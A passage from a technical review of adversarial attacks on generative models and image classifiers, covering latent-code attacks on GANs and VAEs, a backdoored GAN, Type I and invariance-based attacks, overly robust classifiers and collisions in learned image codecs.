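|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR10 | 256 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR10 | 512 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| SVHN | 100 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| SVHN | 256 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
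| SVHN | 512 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| ColorMNIST | 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | not reported |
| ColorMNIST | 256 | 0.23 | 0.17 | not reported |
| ColorMNIST | 512 | 0.21 | 0.16 | not reported |

The smallest of these errors are similar to the ordinary reconstruction errors of Sun and colleagues' VAEs. Making the code look random weakened the attack only slightly on CIFAR10 and somewhat more on the other two datasets. The class label did not prevent the attack, and no label was clearly safer than another.

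The attack failed on ColorMNIST. Pasquini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in the training images. The error fell as their measure of variety rose, but they compared only three training sets. The generator's architecture also seems to matter. GANs built from residual networks, which have shortcut connections, resisted the attack even when trained on CIFAR10.

Larger codes gave better images throughout the table. Pasquini and colleagues write that quality also depends on image size, but all the models in these tests generated images of 32 × 32 pixels. Image size plausibly matters, since a code of 512 numbers has to determine 3,072 pixel values here and over three million in a 1024 × 1024 colour image.

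Work on StyleGAN, a generator of faces at that higher resolution, fits this explanation. StyleGAN turns its random code of 512 numbers into an intermediate code of the same length, which it feeds into the network at 18 places. In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) could not easily reproduce a given image through either code. When they allowed a different intermediate code at each of the 18 places, 9,216 numbers in all, the face generator reproduced cats, dogs, paintings and cars reasonably well.

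However, these extended codes are easy to recognise. Their average distance from the code of StyleGAN's average face was about 31 for faces, 71 for cats, 83 for cars and 104 for paintings. A service that accepts only ordinary codes would reject them.

### Changing a code on its way to the decoder

An attacker can target a VAE's code when the encoder and decoder are in different places. Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, considered an attacker who intercepts the code of a photograph and alters it before it reaches the receiver. They trained a VAE with codes of 200 numbers on CelebA faces and looked for a single shift $\Delta z$ that would add a smile to any unsmiling face. Subtracting it should remove a smile.

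To find the shift, they minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_C\big(D(z+\Delta z),\, 1-y\big) + \|\Delta z\|_p$$

where $D$ is the decoder, $y$ is the original label (1 for a smile, 0 for none) and $\mathcal{L}_C$ is a classifier's loss for the opposite label. The second term keeps the shift small. They tried both the L2 norm and the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes and favours changing only a few numbers.

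The attack worked on a VAE that Creswell and colleagues had trained normally. A separate classifier gave ordinary reconstructions of smiling faces an average confidence of 0.79 for "smile", and gave faces with an added smile 0.98. For "no smile", it gave ordinary reconstructions of unsmiling faces 0.85 and faces with the smile removed 0.95. A receiver might therefore notice that the altered faces were unusually easy to classify. In two other versions of the attack, Creswell and colleagues learned the shift while training the VAE. This sometimes removed the difference in confidence, but it requires the attacker to have access to the training.

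They also estimated whether a receiver could detect the shift from the code. A standard normal number lies within 2.807 of zero 99.5% of the time. Adding 1 to such a number raises the chance of falling outside that range to only 4%, while adding 5 raises it to 98%. By this measure, only two of their six attacks, both using the L2 norm, were likely to go unnoticed, so using the L1 norm to change fewer numbers did not make the attack harder to detect.

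The receiver can detect more by checking the numbers together than by checking each one separately. If the attacker adds 1 to all 200 numbers, few of them look unusual, but the expected squared norm rises from 200 to 400. The squared norm of genuine draws has a standard deviation of only 20, so the receiver can easily detect the change.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space* used a separate change for each code, found in ten gradient steps. Codes had 10 numbers for MNIST, 30 for Fashion MNIST and 128 for CelebA. Reconstructions steadily worsened as the limit on the change increased, and at a limit of 1 the targeted attack turned MNIST digits almost entirely black.

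The size of these changes is unclear. The paper defines the limit as a Euclidean distance, but its algorithm moves each number in the code according to the sign of its gradient and then clips the result, which usually limits each number separately. A random code of 10 numbers has a Euclidean length of about 3.2. A limit of 1 therefore allows a change about a third as long as the code if it applies to the Euclidean distance, and about as long as the code if it applies to each number.

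The paper also tests adversarial training as a defence. After each ordinary training step, the decoder trains on codes attacked with a limit of 0.05 and learns to return the original image. The retrained model did better under attack according to LPIPS, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look. According to structural similarity, it did better against weak attacks but worse against strong ones.

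The paper's evidence is less convincing for its conclusion that deterministic autoencoders, whose encoders give a single code instead of a distribution, are more robust than VAEs. On MNIST, the robustness score based on structural similarity was 0.203 for the deterministic models and 0.183 for the VAEs, and on CelebA the difference was below 1%. But one of those VAEs scored 0.514 in another of the paper's experiments with the same stated settings, so a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence.

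In the same paper, increasing β in a β-TCVAE from 1 to 50 lowered this score from 0.084 to 0.074. Willetts and colleagues had found that a larger β often made attacks on the input harder. The two results can both hold because a larger β makes it harder to move the code by altering the image, but also places the codes closer together, so an attacker who alters the code directly needs only a short step.

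### Who could supply such a code

Ordinary cryptographic authentication would stop the attacks on VAEs. It would detect any change to a transmitted code, however natural the code looked, unless the attacker had the key.

In the web-service scenario, the attacker needs the generator's weights and a way to submit a latent code. Pasquini and colleagues consider this realistic because services often use public models or run the generator in the user's browser. But if the browser generates the image and the service stores whatever the browser sends, the attacker could upload any image and wouldn't need a special code.

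A service can avoid most of the problem by sampling the latent codes itself. It could also let users choose only a seed, the number that starts a random number generator, so that an attacker could only try random codes. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a stronger defender could also inspect the finished picture.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) give evidence in *The Devil is in the GAN* that trying random codes is not very effective. They searched normally trained DCGANs with codes of 100 numbers for an icon of a devil's face. If their pixels run from −1 to 1, the search's error on the usual scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.15 for the CIFAR10 model and 0.51 for the MNIST model. The closest of a million random pictures from the CIFAR10 model had an error of about 0.30.

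Rawat and colleagues' own attack is a backdoor, which the attacker builds into the generator before the victim downloads it. The altered generator produces normal pictures from almost every code, but produces a nearly perfect copy of the icon from one chosen code. An attacker who also knows or controls the victim's random seed can cause the victim to sample that code. Rawat and colleagues argue that a company could suffer even if it never samples the code, because its compliance officer might shut down a generator known to be able to produce illegal content.

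That argument is weaker for a generator nobody has tampered with. If many varied generators can produce almost anything given the right code, the existence of such a code is little evidence about a particular model. *Hijack-GAN* (2020) nevertheless advises owners to consider unintended uses before they release a GAN.

### Security flaw or flexibility?

A GAN's generator is trained only on randomly sampled codes. If sampling almost never reaches a region of codes, training does little to make the generator produce faces there, even if those codes have a typical length and typical moments. Its output there depends on how flexible the network is. Conversely, two very different StyleGAN codes can produce almost the same face.

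The results for code size and variety of training data support the view that out-domain pictures mainly reflect this flexibility. *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (2023) also supports it, showing that diffusion models trained on one kind of image can reconstruct arbitrary images from suitable starting noise. That noise follows a normal distribution but can still be distinguished from the noise for the model's usual images, so a service might be able to build a better test than the one Pasquini and colleagues used.

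A failure is more clearly a flaw if an ordinary user could run into it. In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) looked for starting noise that makes a model fail on a simple prompt such as "A photo of a cat". They changed each number in the noise by at most 1 and used several image classifiers to check whether the cat was missing. The gradient tends to vanish over hundreds of denoising steps, so during the search they also added the change directly at a later step.

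On Stable Diffusion 2.1, human raters confirmed 80.7% of the failures, and statistical tests flagged 12.7% of the noise codes as unlikely draws. For a standard gradient attack, raters confirmed 12.5% of the failures, and the tests flagged 75.0% of the codes. Some codes produced distorted pictures, while others produced a natural-looking background without the requested object.

Liu and colleagues found that the codes for distorted pictures formed connected regions, and that random sampling could produce both distorted pictures and pictures unrelated to the prompt. For five of the weakest object categories, random codes gave unrelated pictures 2.7% of the time on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2% on version 1.5 and 50.5% on GLIDE, an older model. Rejecting unusual codes would not prevent these failures, because the codes that cause them are ordinary draws from the prior.

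## Classifiers that do not react to real changes

The names Type I and Type II come from work on image classifiers. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, compare the attacked classifier $f_1$ with an oracle $f_2$, which always gives the right label. In practice, the oracle is a group of people. Starting from an image $x$ that both label correctly, the attacker looks for an $x'$ such that

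$$\text{Type II:} \;\; f_1(x') \ne f_1(x), \;\; f_2(x') = f_2(x) \qquad\quad \text{Type I:} \;\; f_1(x') = f_1(x), \;\; f_2(x') \ne f_2(x)$$

A Type II attack alters an image of a "3" so that the classifier labels it an "8", even though it is still a "3". A Type I attack changes the image into an actual "8", but the classifier still labels it a "3".

If "3" is the positive class, rejecting a real "3" is a false negative, or Type II error, and accepting an "8" as a "3" is a false positive, or Type I error. Later work adopted these names. *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), for example, applies the Type I attack to face recognition, to hide a picture's content from people without changing the network's output.

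These definitions contain no norm. Whether a change matters depends on the oracle, so a change to a few pixels can count as a Type I attack if it turns a "3" into a "5".

### Unnecessary and missing features

Tang and colleagues explain the two attacks by comparing the features that the classifier and the oracle use. Suppose each data point has three coordinates, the oracle uses the first two, and a classifier learns to separate the training data perfectly with the first and third. Changing the third coordinate, an unnecessary feature, can alter the classifier's answer but not the oracle's, which makes a Type II attack possible. The second coordinate is a missing feature, and a Type I attack can change it to alter the oracle's answer because the classifier doesn't use it.

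Their second example has 100 coordinates. The points lie on two concentric spheres with radii 0.8 and 1, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. It has only 90 hidden units, so after a suitable rotation of the axes it computes

$$f_1(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{90} \alpha_i z_i^2 - 1$$

and ignores the last ten coordinates. After training on 64 million points, it misclassified fewer than one in 10,000 test points.

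To attack it, take a point on the inner sphere whose ten ignored coordinates are zero. Its squared length is 0.8² = 0.64. Setting each ignored coordinate to √0.036, or about 0.19, adds 10 × 0.036 = 0.36, so the squared length becomes 1. The point is now on the outer sphere, but $f_1$ has not changed at all. (If the ignored coordinates don't start at zero, the attacker needs slightly different values. A typical point has a tenth of its squared length in them, and replacing them with 0.19 would give a radius of only 0.97.)

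Random testing is unlikely to reveal the problem. For random points on the outer sphere, the ignored coordinates account for 10% of the squared length on average, and they account for 36% or more in fewer than one case in 100,000.

Tang and colleagues write that a Type II attack on this classifier is difficult, but Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found both attacks on a similar classifier that ignores 10 of 500 coordinates. A point on the inner sphere can move to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A point on the outer sphere can stay there while the coordinates the classifier uses shrink and the ignored ones grow, until the classifier labels it as inner. A missing feature can therefore make both attacks possible, although each works from only one of the spheres.

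### Turning one digit or face into another

Following the gradient with respect to the pixels usually produces something like noise, which does not turn a "4" into a "5". Tang and colleagues therefore search the latent codes of a supervised VAE, a VAE trained together with a classifier that predicts the label from the code. This added classifier takes the place of the oracle during the search. The attack minimises

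$$L_2(z, y') + k\,L_1(D(z), y) + \alpha\,(1 - d(z)) + \gamma\|z\|_2$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $y$ is the original label and $y'$ the new one. $L_2$ is the added classifier's loss for the new label, and $L_1$ is the attacked classifier's loss for the original label. The network $d$ estimates whether a code resembles those of real images, because the added classifier is unreliable elsewhere. The search works as follows:

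1. Encode the original image and start from its mean code.
2. Adjust the code with $k$ near zero, so that the decoded picture can turn into the new class.
3. Increase $k$ to bring the attacked classifier back to the original label.
4. Decode the final code.

In one example, a "4" became a "5", and a small digit classifier still labelled it a "4" with 99.41% confidence.

The attack on faces targeted FaceNet, a face-recognition network that turns each picture into a vector and treats two pictures as the same person if their vectors are less than 1.242 apart. The attack had to change the face's apparent gender while FaceNet still matched it to the original. Thirty annotators judged whether each result was a face and whether it showed someone of a different gender. The average success rate on 1,000 CelebA images was 69.8%.

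VAE pictures tend to be blurred, which could make faces more alike even without an attack, so it would help to know how often FaceNet matches pictures of two different people after the same VAE has reconstructed them. Tang and colleagues also ran the search on StyleGAN's codes, and Sun and colleagues later adapted the Type I attack to VAEs.

### Defences built for the other attack

Tang and colleagues tested a detector called feature squeezing, which smooths an image, reduces it to black and white, and flags it if the classifier's output changes too much. On MNIST, at the lowest of three thresholds, it flagged between 87% and 99.8% of Type II examples, depending on the attack, but only 31% of Type I examples. It also flagged 23% of unaltered images. At the highest threshold, it flagged at least 73% of Type II examples, 8% of Type I examples and 5% of unaltered images.

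This detector looks for fragile, noise-like changes, and a picture from a decoder contains few of them. A detector trained to recognise VAE pictures might find Type I examples easily, so the result doesn't show that they are hard to detect in general.

Retraining the classifier on Type II examples did little against Type I attacks either. A digit classifier retrained to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked version got 98.5% of Type II examples right but only 14.2% of Type I examples. This is unsurprising, because a Type I attacker wants the outputs to be similar.

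FaceNet's accuracy on Type I examples was 11% to 14% after retraining on Type II examples, compared with 55% after retraining on Type I examples. Retraining on Type I examples also appeared to protect against Type II attacks, with an accuracy of about 99%. But Tang and colleagues had computed all these examples against the original FaceNet. Small changes designed for one set of weights may stop working when the weights change, so a new attack on the retrained network would be a better test.

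### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied what a classifier ignores by building one that can run backwards. Its output contains as many numbers as the input image. The first 1,000 are the logits for the ImageNet classes, and the classification does not use the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

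The invertible network was about as accurate as some ordinary classifiers, with an ImageNet error of 29.5% against 30.4% for ResNet-18. The researchers also found the failure in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by adjusting images until their logits nearly matched those of unrelated images.

They attribute this partly to the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, which rewards a network for predicting the label even if it uses one sufficient feature and ignores the others. To show this, they added a single pixel to each training digit, whose position revealed the class, and removed it for the test. An ordinary ResNet then got 74% of the digits wrong.

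To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers, and train the main network to make that prediction fail. This reduced the error to 35%. They claim an improvement of about 38 percentage points over the ResNet, but the same invertible network with the ordinary loss had an error of 57%, so the new loss accounts for about 22 of those points.

It is debatable whether such pictures reveal a separate weakness. A picture that looks like a dog but has the logits of a goose is also a Type II example if the attacker started from the dog. Jacobsen and colleagues accept that, if the size of the change is not limited, the two attacks can produce the same picture and differ only in their starting point. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, add that an attacker with no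 limit could simply look for an ordinary "3" that the classifier mislabels as an "8" and use it as the result of a Type I attack on an "8".

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, start with one picture, such as a goose, and gradually change it towards another, such as a terrier. At each step, they remove the part of the change that lies along the gradient of the classifier's loss, then make a small correction to restore the classifier's confidence. For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final pictures differed from their targets by an average RMSD of 0.008, or about two brightness levels out of 255, yet the network still gave them the starting picture's label.

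The network's average confidence in the original label was 0.96 along the straight line between the starting and final pictures. A Type II attack on the terrier could also have produced those final pictures, but with standard targeted attacks, the confidence fell to nearly zero between the attacked picture and a real picture of the class it imitated. The region that the network labels "goose" therefore extends without a break to pictures that people would call terriers, which a list of separate misclassified pictures would not show.

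### Why robustness to one attack can weaken the other

Tramèr and colleagues avoid the trivial attack by limiting the norm of the change. Their Type I examples must differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$, yet people must label them differently from the original. Some classifiers are guaranteed to keep the same label for every change within that limit, and this guarantee makes them misclassify these examples.

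The norm of a change to an image does not always match how large the change looks to people. Replacing the goldfinch in one ImageNet photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 norm of 19, yet random noise with the same norm is imperceptible. No single limit on the norm can therefore ensure that a classifier reacts to real changes and ignores imperceptible ones. If it keeps its label for every change up to a norm of 20, it must label the pineapple a goldfinch. If it does so only up to 18, an imperceptible change with a norm of 19 may still mislead it.

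A better distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as perfect classification. They call a distance perfect if it places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, one could classify perfectly by storing one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a perfect distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise.

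The proof's standard is so strict that almost no practical distance meets it, and the proof does not show how serious the conflict is for a given norm. The conflict also comes from the goal of keeping the label constant within a fixed distance, and a classifier that always agreed with people would resist both attacks.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) give a simple example. Most pixels in MNIST are nearly black or nearly white, so a classifier can use a threshold to set every pixel to pure black or white before classifying the digit. This makes it very robust to small L∞ changes. But an attacker can add grey strokes just below the threshold that make a "1" look like a "4" to a person. The classifier still outputs "1" because thresholding removes the strokes.

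### The test on handwritten digits

To build Type I examples, Tramèr and colleagues took 100 MNIST test digits and searched for the closest training image of another class to each one, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then made each digit more like that image, either changing no pixel by more than 0.3 or 0.4 (an L∞ limit) or replacing only a limited number of pixels (an L0 limit). One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

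With a budget of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded for 37% of the digits and the hand-made changes for 88%. With a budget of 0.3, the rates were 21% and 26%. The L0 attack succeeded for 55% of the digits and changed about 26 pixels on average.

The table compares accuracy under an ordinary Type II attack with agreement with people on the successful automated Type I examples.

| Classifier | Accuracy, Type II attack, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, Type I, L∞ 0.3 | Agreement, Type I, L∞ 0.4 | Agreement, Type I, L0 |
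|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| Binary-ABS (black-and-white pixels) | 77% | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| Adversarial training, L∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 1% | 5% | 19% | 27% |

The classifiers most robust to the L∞ attack never agreed with people on the Type I examples at 0.3, but that result comes from only about 21 images. The comparison also depends on which undefended classifier is used. In the 2019 version of the experiment, the undefended classifier agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples and none of the L∞ examples, about the same as the classifier trained against L∞ attacks.

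Another experiment gives stronger evidence because it keeps the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network with increasing budgets, and it agreed with people less often as the budget grew. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

They also tested a certified classifier, which provably gives the correct original label for 87% of test digits after any change up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve. For the automated examples, the paper gives the agreement as 60% in one place and 63% in another. These examples include attacks that failed to change the human label, so a classifier that always kept the original label would score about 63%. The result is therefore little evidence that the certified classifier noticed any of the real changes. The proof is correct,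 but it guarantees the original label even when the digit has become another one.

### How an overly robust classifier can pass its tests

These classifiers do well on ordinary test images even though they ignore real changes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in a tidy dataset but do not define it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an "8", and L∞ changes of 0.4 hardly affect that number.

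In their simplified model, the true label depends on the sign of a coordinate that is either ½ or −½, so a change slightly larger than ½ can reverse its sign. A second coordinate is either 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the collected data. A classifier that uses only the second coordinate is almost always right, even when an attacker can change each coordinate by 0.99. But its output stays the same when the attacker reverses the sign of the first coordinate and so changes the true label. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the classifier has replaced a missing feature with an unnecessary one that is hard to change.

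Rotating and shifting the training digits made the second kind of feature less useful and improved the classifiers' agreement with people. Even so, classifiers trained against large L∞ changes still agreed with people less often than an undefended classifier did.

### Later evidence on the conflict

*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of attack when a network trains on both kinds of example at once, instead of one after the other. The paper uses labels from people because it finds that the earlier method of generating Type I examples does not label them correctly. The robustness result suggests that the conflict is less severe in practice than the digit experiments imply. It does not refute the argument about norms, because a network that learns the new labels no longer gives the same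 label to every input within the budget.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that the conflict partly remains at the budgets researchers use for photographs, which are smaller than the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. They attacked a highly robust CIFAR-10 classifier with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, and 2,629 of 10,000 images misled it. Three people and GPT-4 labelled those images, and Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same new label as the classifier.

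The benchmark counts those answers as errors, although the classifier reacted to a real change. To get a perfect score, it would have to ignore such changes. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score about 90% on the benchmark. That figure is uncertain because all three raters belonged to the research team, and they mislabelled some of the unaltered images.

For larger photographs, the evidence is mixed on whether adversarial training makes classifiers more invariant. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured confidence in the original label over triangles between a starting picture and two of their final pictures. Adversarial training made a ResNet-50 more invariant, raising its average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83, but it lowered the average from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, which has a different architecture. The final pictures for both adversarially trained networks were also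 further from their targets and sometimes contained visible traces of the starting picture.

Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that supports the same conclusion as those traces. In adversarially trained networks, it is hard to find two pictures that look different to people but have nearly the same logits. They reply that their own result concerns the final label after a limited change, and that two pictures can have the same label with quite different logits.

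## Very different inputs that give nearly the same output

A classifier can ignore most of an image and still give the right label. An autoencoder is supposed to reproduce its input, so it is clearly wrong if it returns the same picture for two very different images. Sun and colleagues designed two attacks that cause this error in VAEs and a related attack on StyleGAN, which is a GAN.

### The three attacks

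The image-space attack changes the pixels of the input. If $x_o$ is the original image and $G$ is the whole VAE, it starts from $x = x_o$ and minimises

$$L_x = \|G(x) - x_o\| - \lambda\,\|x - x_o\|$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original image. The second term, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, pushes the input away from that image.

The first version of the paper has a plus sign in front of $\lambda$. Minimising that loss would shrink the input distance instead of increasing it, unless $\lambda$ were negative. A later version by Sun and colleagues has a minus sign. The tables are the same in both versions and the input changes are large, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

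The code-space attack changes a latent code $z$ and uses the decoded picture $D(z)$ as the altered input. The VAE then has to encode and decode that picture:

$$L_z = \|G(D(z)) - G(x_o)\| + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \varepsilon - \|z - \mathrm{encoder}(x_o)\|\big)$$

The second part of this loss is called a hinge. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the codes are 3 apart, the hinge adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. If they are 5 or more apart, it adds nothing. The attack therefore gains by moving the code up to $\varepsilon$ away but not by going further, which should help to keep the code in a region where the decoder works properly. Because the decoder draws the altered input, it should contain less sharp noise than an image changed pixel by pixel. (The later version of the paper has a minus sign here too, which would pull the code back to its starting point. Each version therefore has one wrong sign.)

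The attack on StyleGAN changes the intermediate code $w$, which the synthesis network $S$ turns into a face:

$$L_w = \mathrm{mean}\,|S(w) - S(w_o)| + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \varepsilon - \mathrm{mean}\,|w - w_o|\big)$$

Here the weight $\lambda$ changes during the search. It starts large, so that the code moves far away and the face turns into someone else's. It then decreases, and the search brings the original face back without bringing back the original code. If $o$ is the output distance and $h$ is the hinge, the rule for the weight is

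$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \alpha(\beta o - h) + \min(h - \hat{L},\, 0)$$

The last term lowers $\lambda$ once the hinge is below a threshold $\hat{L}$, meaning the code has moved almost far enough. The middle term initially raises $\lambda$, because $o$ grows and $h$ shrinks as the face changes. Sun and colleagues set $\beta$ to $h/o$ at the beginning, but they also start the search at $w = w_o$. There $o$ is zero, so the formula would divide by zero and the search would have no gradient to follow. In practice they must have started from a slightly different code or handled the first step in another way.

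All three attacks count as successful when the input distance reaches one threshold and the output distance is below another. Sun and colleagues report that every attack on MNIST and SVHN succeeded, but the main paper doesn't give the threshold values, so the measured distances are more informative.

### Results on digits, house numbers and faces

The table gives average distances as RMSD. The output change is the distance between the reconstructions of the original and altered images. The last column shows how far the VAE's reconstructions are from unaltered images.

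| Dataset | Attack | Input change | Output change | Ordinary reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Image space | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Image space | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| CelebA | Image space | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| MNIST | Code space | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| SVHN | Code space | 0.247 | 0.042 | 0.036 |

The image-space attack on MNIST changed the digits by an RMSD of 0.611, slightly more than replacing them with random noise would. Replacing every pixel of a pure black-and-white image with a random value between 0 and 1 gives an RMSD of about 0.577, the square root of 1/3. Yet the two reconstructions differed by less than the VAE's ordinary error.

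The code-space attack on MNIST is much less convincing. Its input change is only about twice its output change. It is also only about twice the input change of 0.105 in Kos and colleagues' latent attack, which was designed to keep that change small. A change of this size can still matter if it turns one digit into another, but these averages do not show that it did.

For CelebA, Sun and colleagues also used two face-recognition networks, FaceNet and InsightFace, to compare the reconstructions. The average FaceNet distance was 0.453, well below their limit of 1.2 for the same person. The average InsightFace similarity was 0.878, above the required 0.6. These scores support the claim that the outputs show the same person, but neither network compared the inputs.

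### How far the StyleGAN codes moved

The StyleGAN attack also kept the face nearly the same. The average output distance was 0.049, with a FaceNet distance of 0.332 and an InsightFace similarity of 0.923. It is much less clear how far the codes moved, because Sun and colleagues measured this with an unusual formula:

$$\mathrm{Dev} = \frac{1}{n}\left\|\frac{w - w_o}{w_o}\right\|_2 \times 100\%$$

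The formula divides the change in each of the code's $n$ entries by the entry's original value, which may be close to zero. Suppose a code has 512 entries and only one of them changes, from 0.0001 to 0.1. The ratio for that entry is 999, and dividing by 512 gives a deviation of 195%, although the code has hardly changed.

The result also depends on the length of the code, because the formula divides an L2 norm by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. If all 512 entries of a code change by 150%, the formula gives a deviation of only 6.6%.

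The reported values are also inconsistent. According to the text, all the deviations are above 150%, but the table gives an average of 0.188, which would be 18.8%. A misplaced decimal point could explain this, since an average of 188% would fit the text. It would be more informative to compare the distance between $w$ and $w_o$ with the usual distance between the intermediate codes of two random faces.

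The attack changes $w$ directly, so there may be no random code $z$ from which StyleGAN would produce the altered $w$. If there is none, the attack shows that some changes to $w$ barely affect the synthesis network's output, but not that two inputs to the whole generator give the same face.

### Why compression makes the attack possible

An autoencoder for two-pixel images could store only the average of the two pixels. It would encode (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (0, 1) as 0.5 and reconstruct all three as (0.5, 0.5). The three inputs are clearly different, but the code does not record how they differ.

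The same happens in a larger linear autoencoder, which projects an image of 784 pixels onto 50 directions. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $U$, are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the autoencoder computes

$$G(x) = UU^{T}x$$

A change $v$ to the input therefore changes the output by $UU^{T}v$. This is the part of $v$ that lies along the 50 directions, so it is never longer than $v$. A small input change cannot cause a large output change, which rules out a Type II attack. But there are 784 − 50 = 734 independent directions perpendicular to the columns of $U$, and changes along them have no effect on the output. The attacker can combine these directions freely, as long as every pixel stays between 0 and 1. (This limit matters for digits, because black pixels can only get brighter.)

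Even random noise has little effect on this model's output. If the noise has no preferred direction, on average 50/784, or 6.4%, of its squared length lies along the 50 directions, so the output changes by about a quarter as much as the input. An input change of 0.611 would change the output by about 0.15, compared with the 0.059 that Sun and colleagues achieved on their nonlinear VAE. They do not report a test with random noise, so it is unclear how much of their result comes from the optimisation.

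Nonlinear encoders can't avoid the problem altogether. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, a standard result in topology, implies that every continuous encoder from 784 pixels to 50 numbers gives exactly the same code to some image and its photographic negative. In addition, at least 734 of the pixels in these images can be pure black or white. The proof is short:

1. Assign each pixel a random vector of 51 numbers.
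2. Pick a direction in 51-dimensional space and draw an image from it. A pixel is white if its vector points clearly along the direction, black if it points clearly the opposite way, and grey in a narrow band between. The opposite direction then gives the negative of the image.
3. According to the theorem, any continuous map from these directions to 50 numbers has the same value for some pair of opposite directions. The encoder therefore gives the same code to an image and its negative.
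4. At most 50 of the random vectors can be perpendicular to any one direction, so the band can be made narrow enough that no image has more than 50 grey pixels.

The RMSD between the two images is at least 0.96, almost the maximum of 1. But the images would probably look like random patterns, and the theorem doesn't imply that any particular digit has such a partner. Experiments are still needed to find out whether an attacker can start from a chosen image.

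The code-space attack also relies on the encoder not always returning $z$ for the picture $D(z)$. If it always did, the VAE would reconstruct that picture correctly and the attack would fail. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, found that the encoders of normally trained VAEs do not reliably recover $z$. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured digit, the picture gradually drifted from the original. They point out that ordinary training fits the encoder only on the training images and does not control what it does with other pictures.

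To correct this, Cemgil and colleagues decode a code $z$ during training, encode the resulting picture to get $z'$, and penalise the difference. For a constant $\rho$ just below 1, the penalty is $\|z' - \rho z\|^2 / (2(1-\rho^2))$, which penalises differences more heavily as $\rho$ approaches 1. The method also works on a VAE that has already been trained, without the original training data. They tested it against small input changes, not Type I attacks, but it should make the code-space attack harder because it reduces the inconsistency the attack needs.

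StyleGAN's generator expands a short code into a much larger image, so compression doesn't explain the StyleGAN result. Part of the explanation may be that some layers use little of the code. In the 1024 × 1024 model, each layer at the highest resolution has 16 channels, and the code sets a scale and an offset for each channel. At least 480 of the code's 512 directions therefore have no effect on those 32 numbers or on the layer. An attacker could exploit this by changing the code separately at each of the 18 places where it enters the network. Sun and colleagues seem to have done this, since their paper plots an "18-dimensional" code, but they don't say so clearly.

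### Exact collisions in image codecs

The swapped pictures of Madden and colleagues are an extreme case of the same problem. The swap resembles a Type II attack on the source image, although the change is not very small. The altered image also differs greatly from the target, but gives exactly the same file and therefore the same output. For one codec, the altered images had an average structural similarity (MSSSIM) of 0.75 to the source but only 0.14 to the target.

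Stronger compression made the attack easier. On two fairly simple codecs, it always succeeded at the three lowest quality settings, which produce the smallest files. At the fourth setting, it succeeded for 32% of CelebA faces and more than 90% of the images from two other datasets. It never succeeded at higher settings. A third codec, with a more elaborate probability model, was harder to attack. The attack succeeded 4% to 33% of the time at its two lowest settings and never at higher ones. No attack produced a collision for ordinary JPEG.

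These results fit the argument about compression, but the attack's failure at high quality doesn't prove that collisions are impossible there. The attack succeeds only if every rounded number matches, so a search that comes close still counts as a failure.

Madden and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the distance between two colliding images, proportional to the largest possible ratio of the distance between two images to the distance between their codes. If an encoder is continuous and its code has fewer numbers than the image, some different images have the same code before rounding, so this ratio is infinite and the limit doesn't rule out any collisions.

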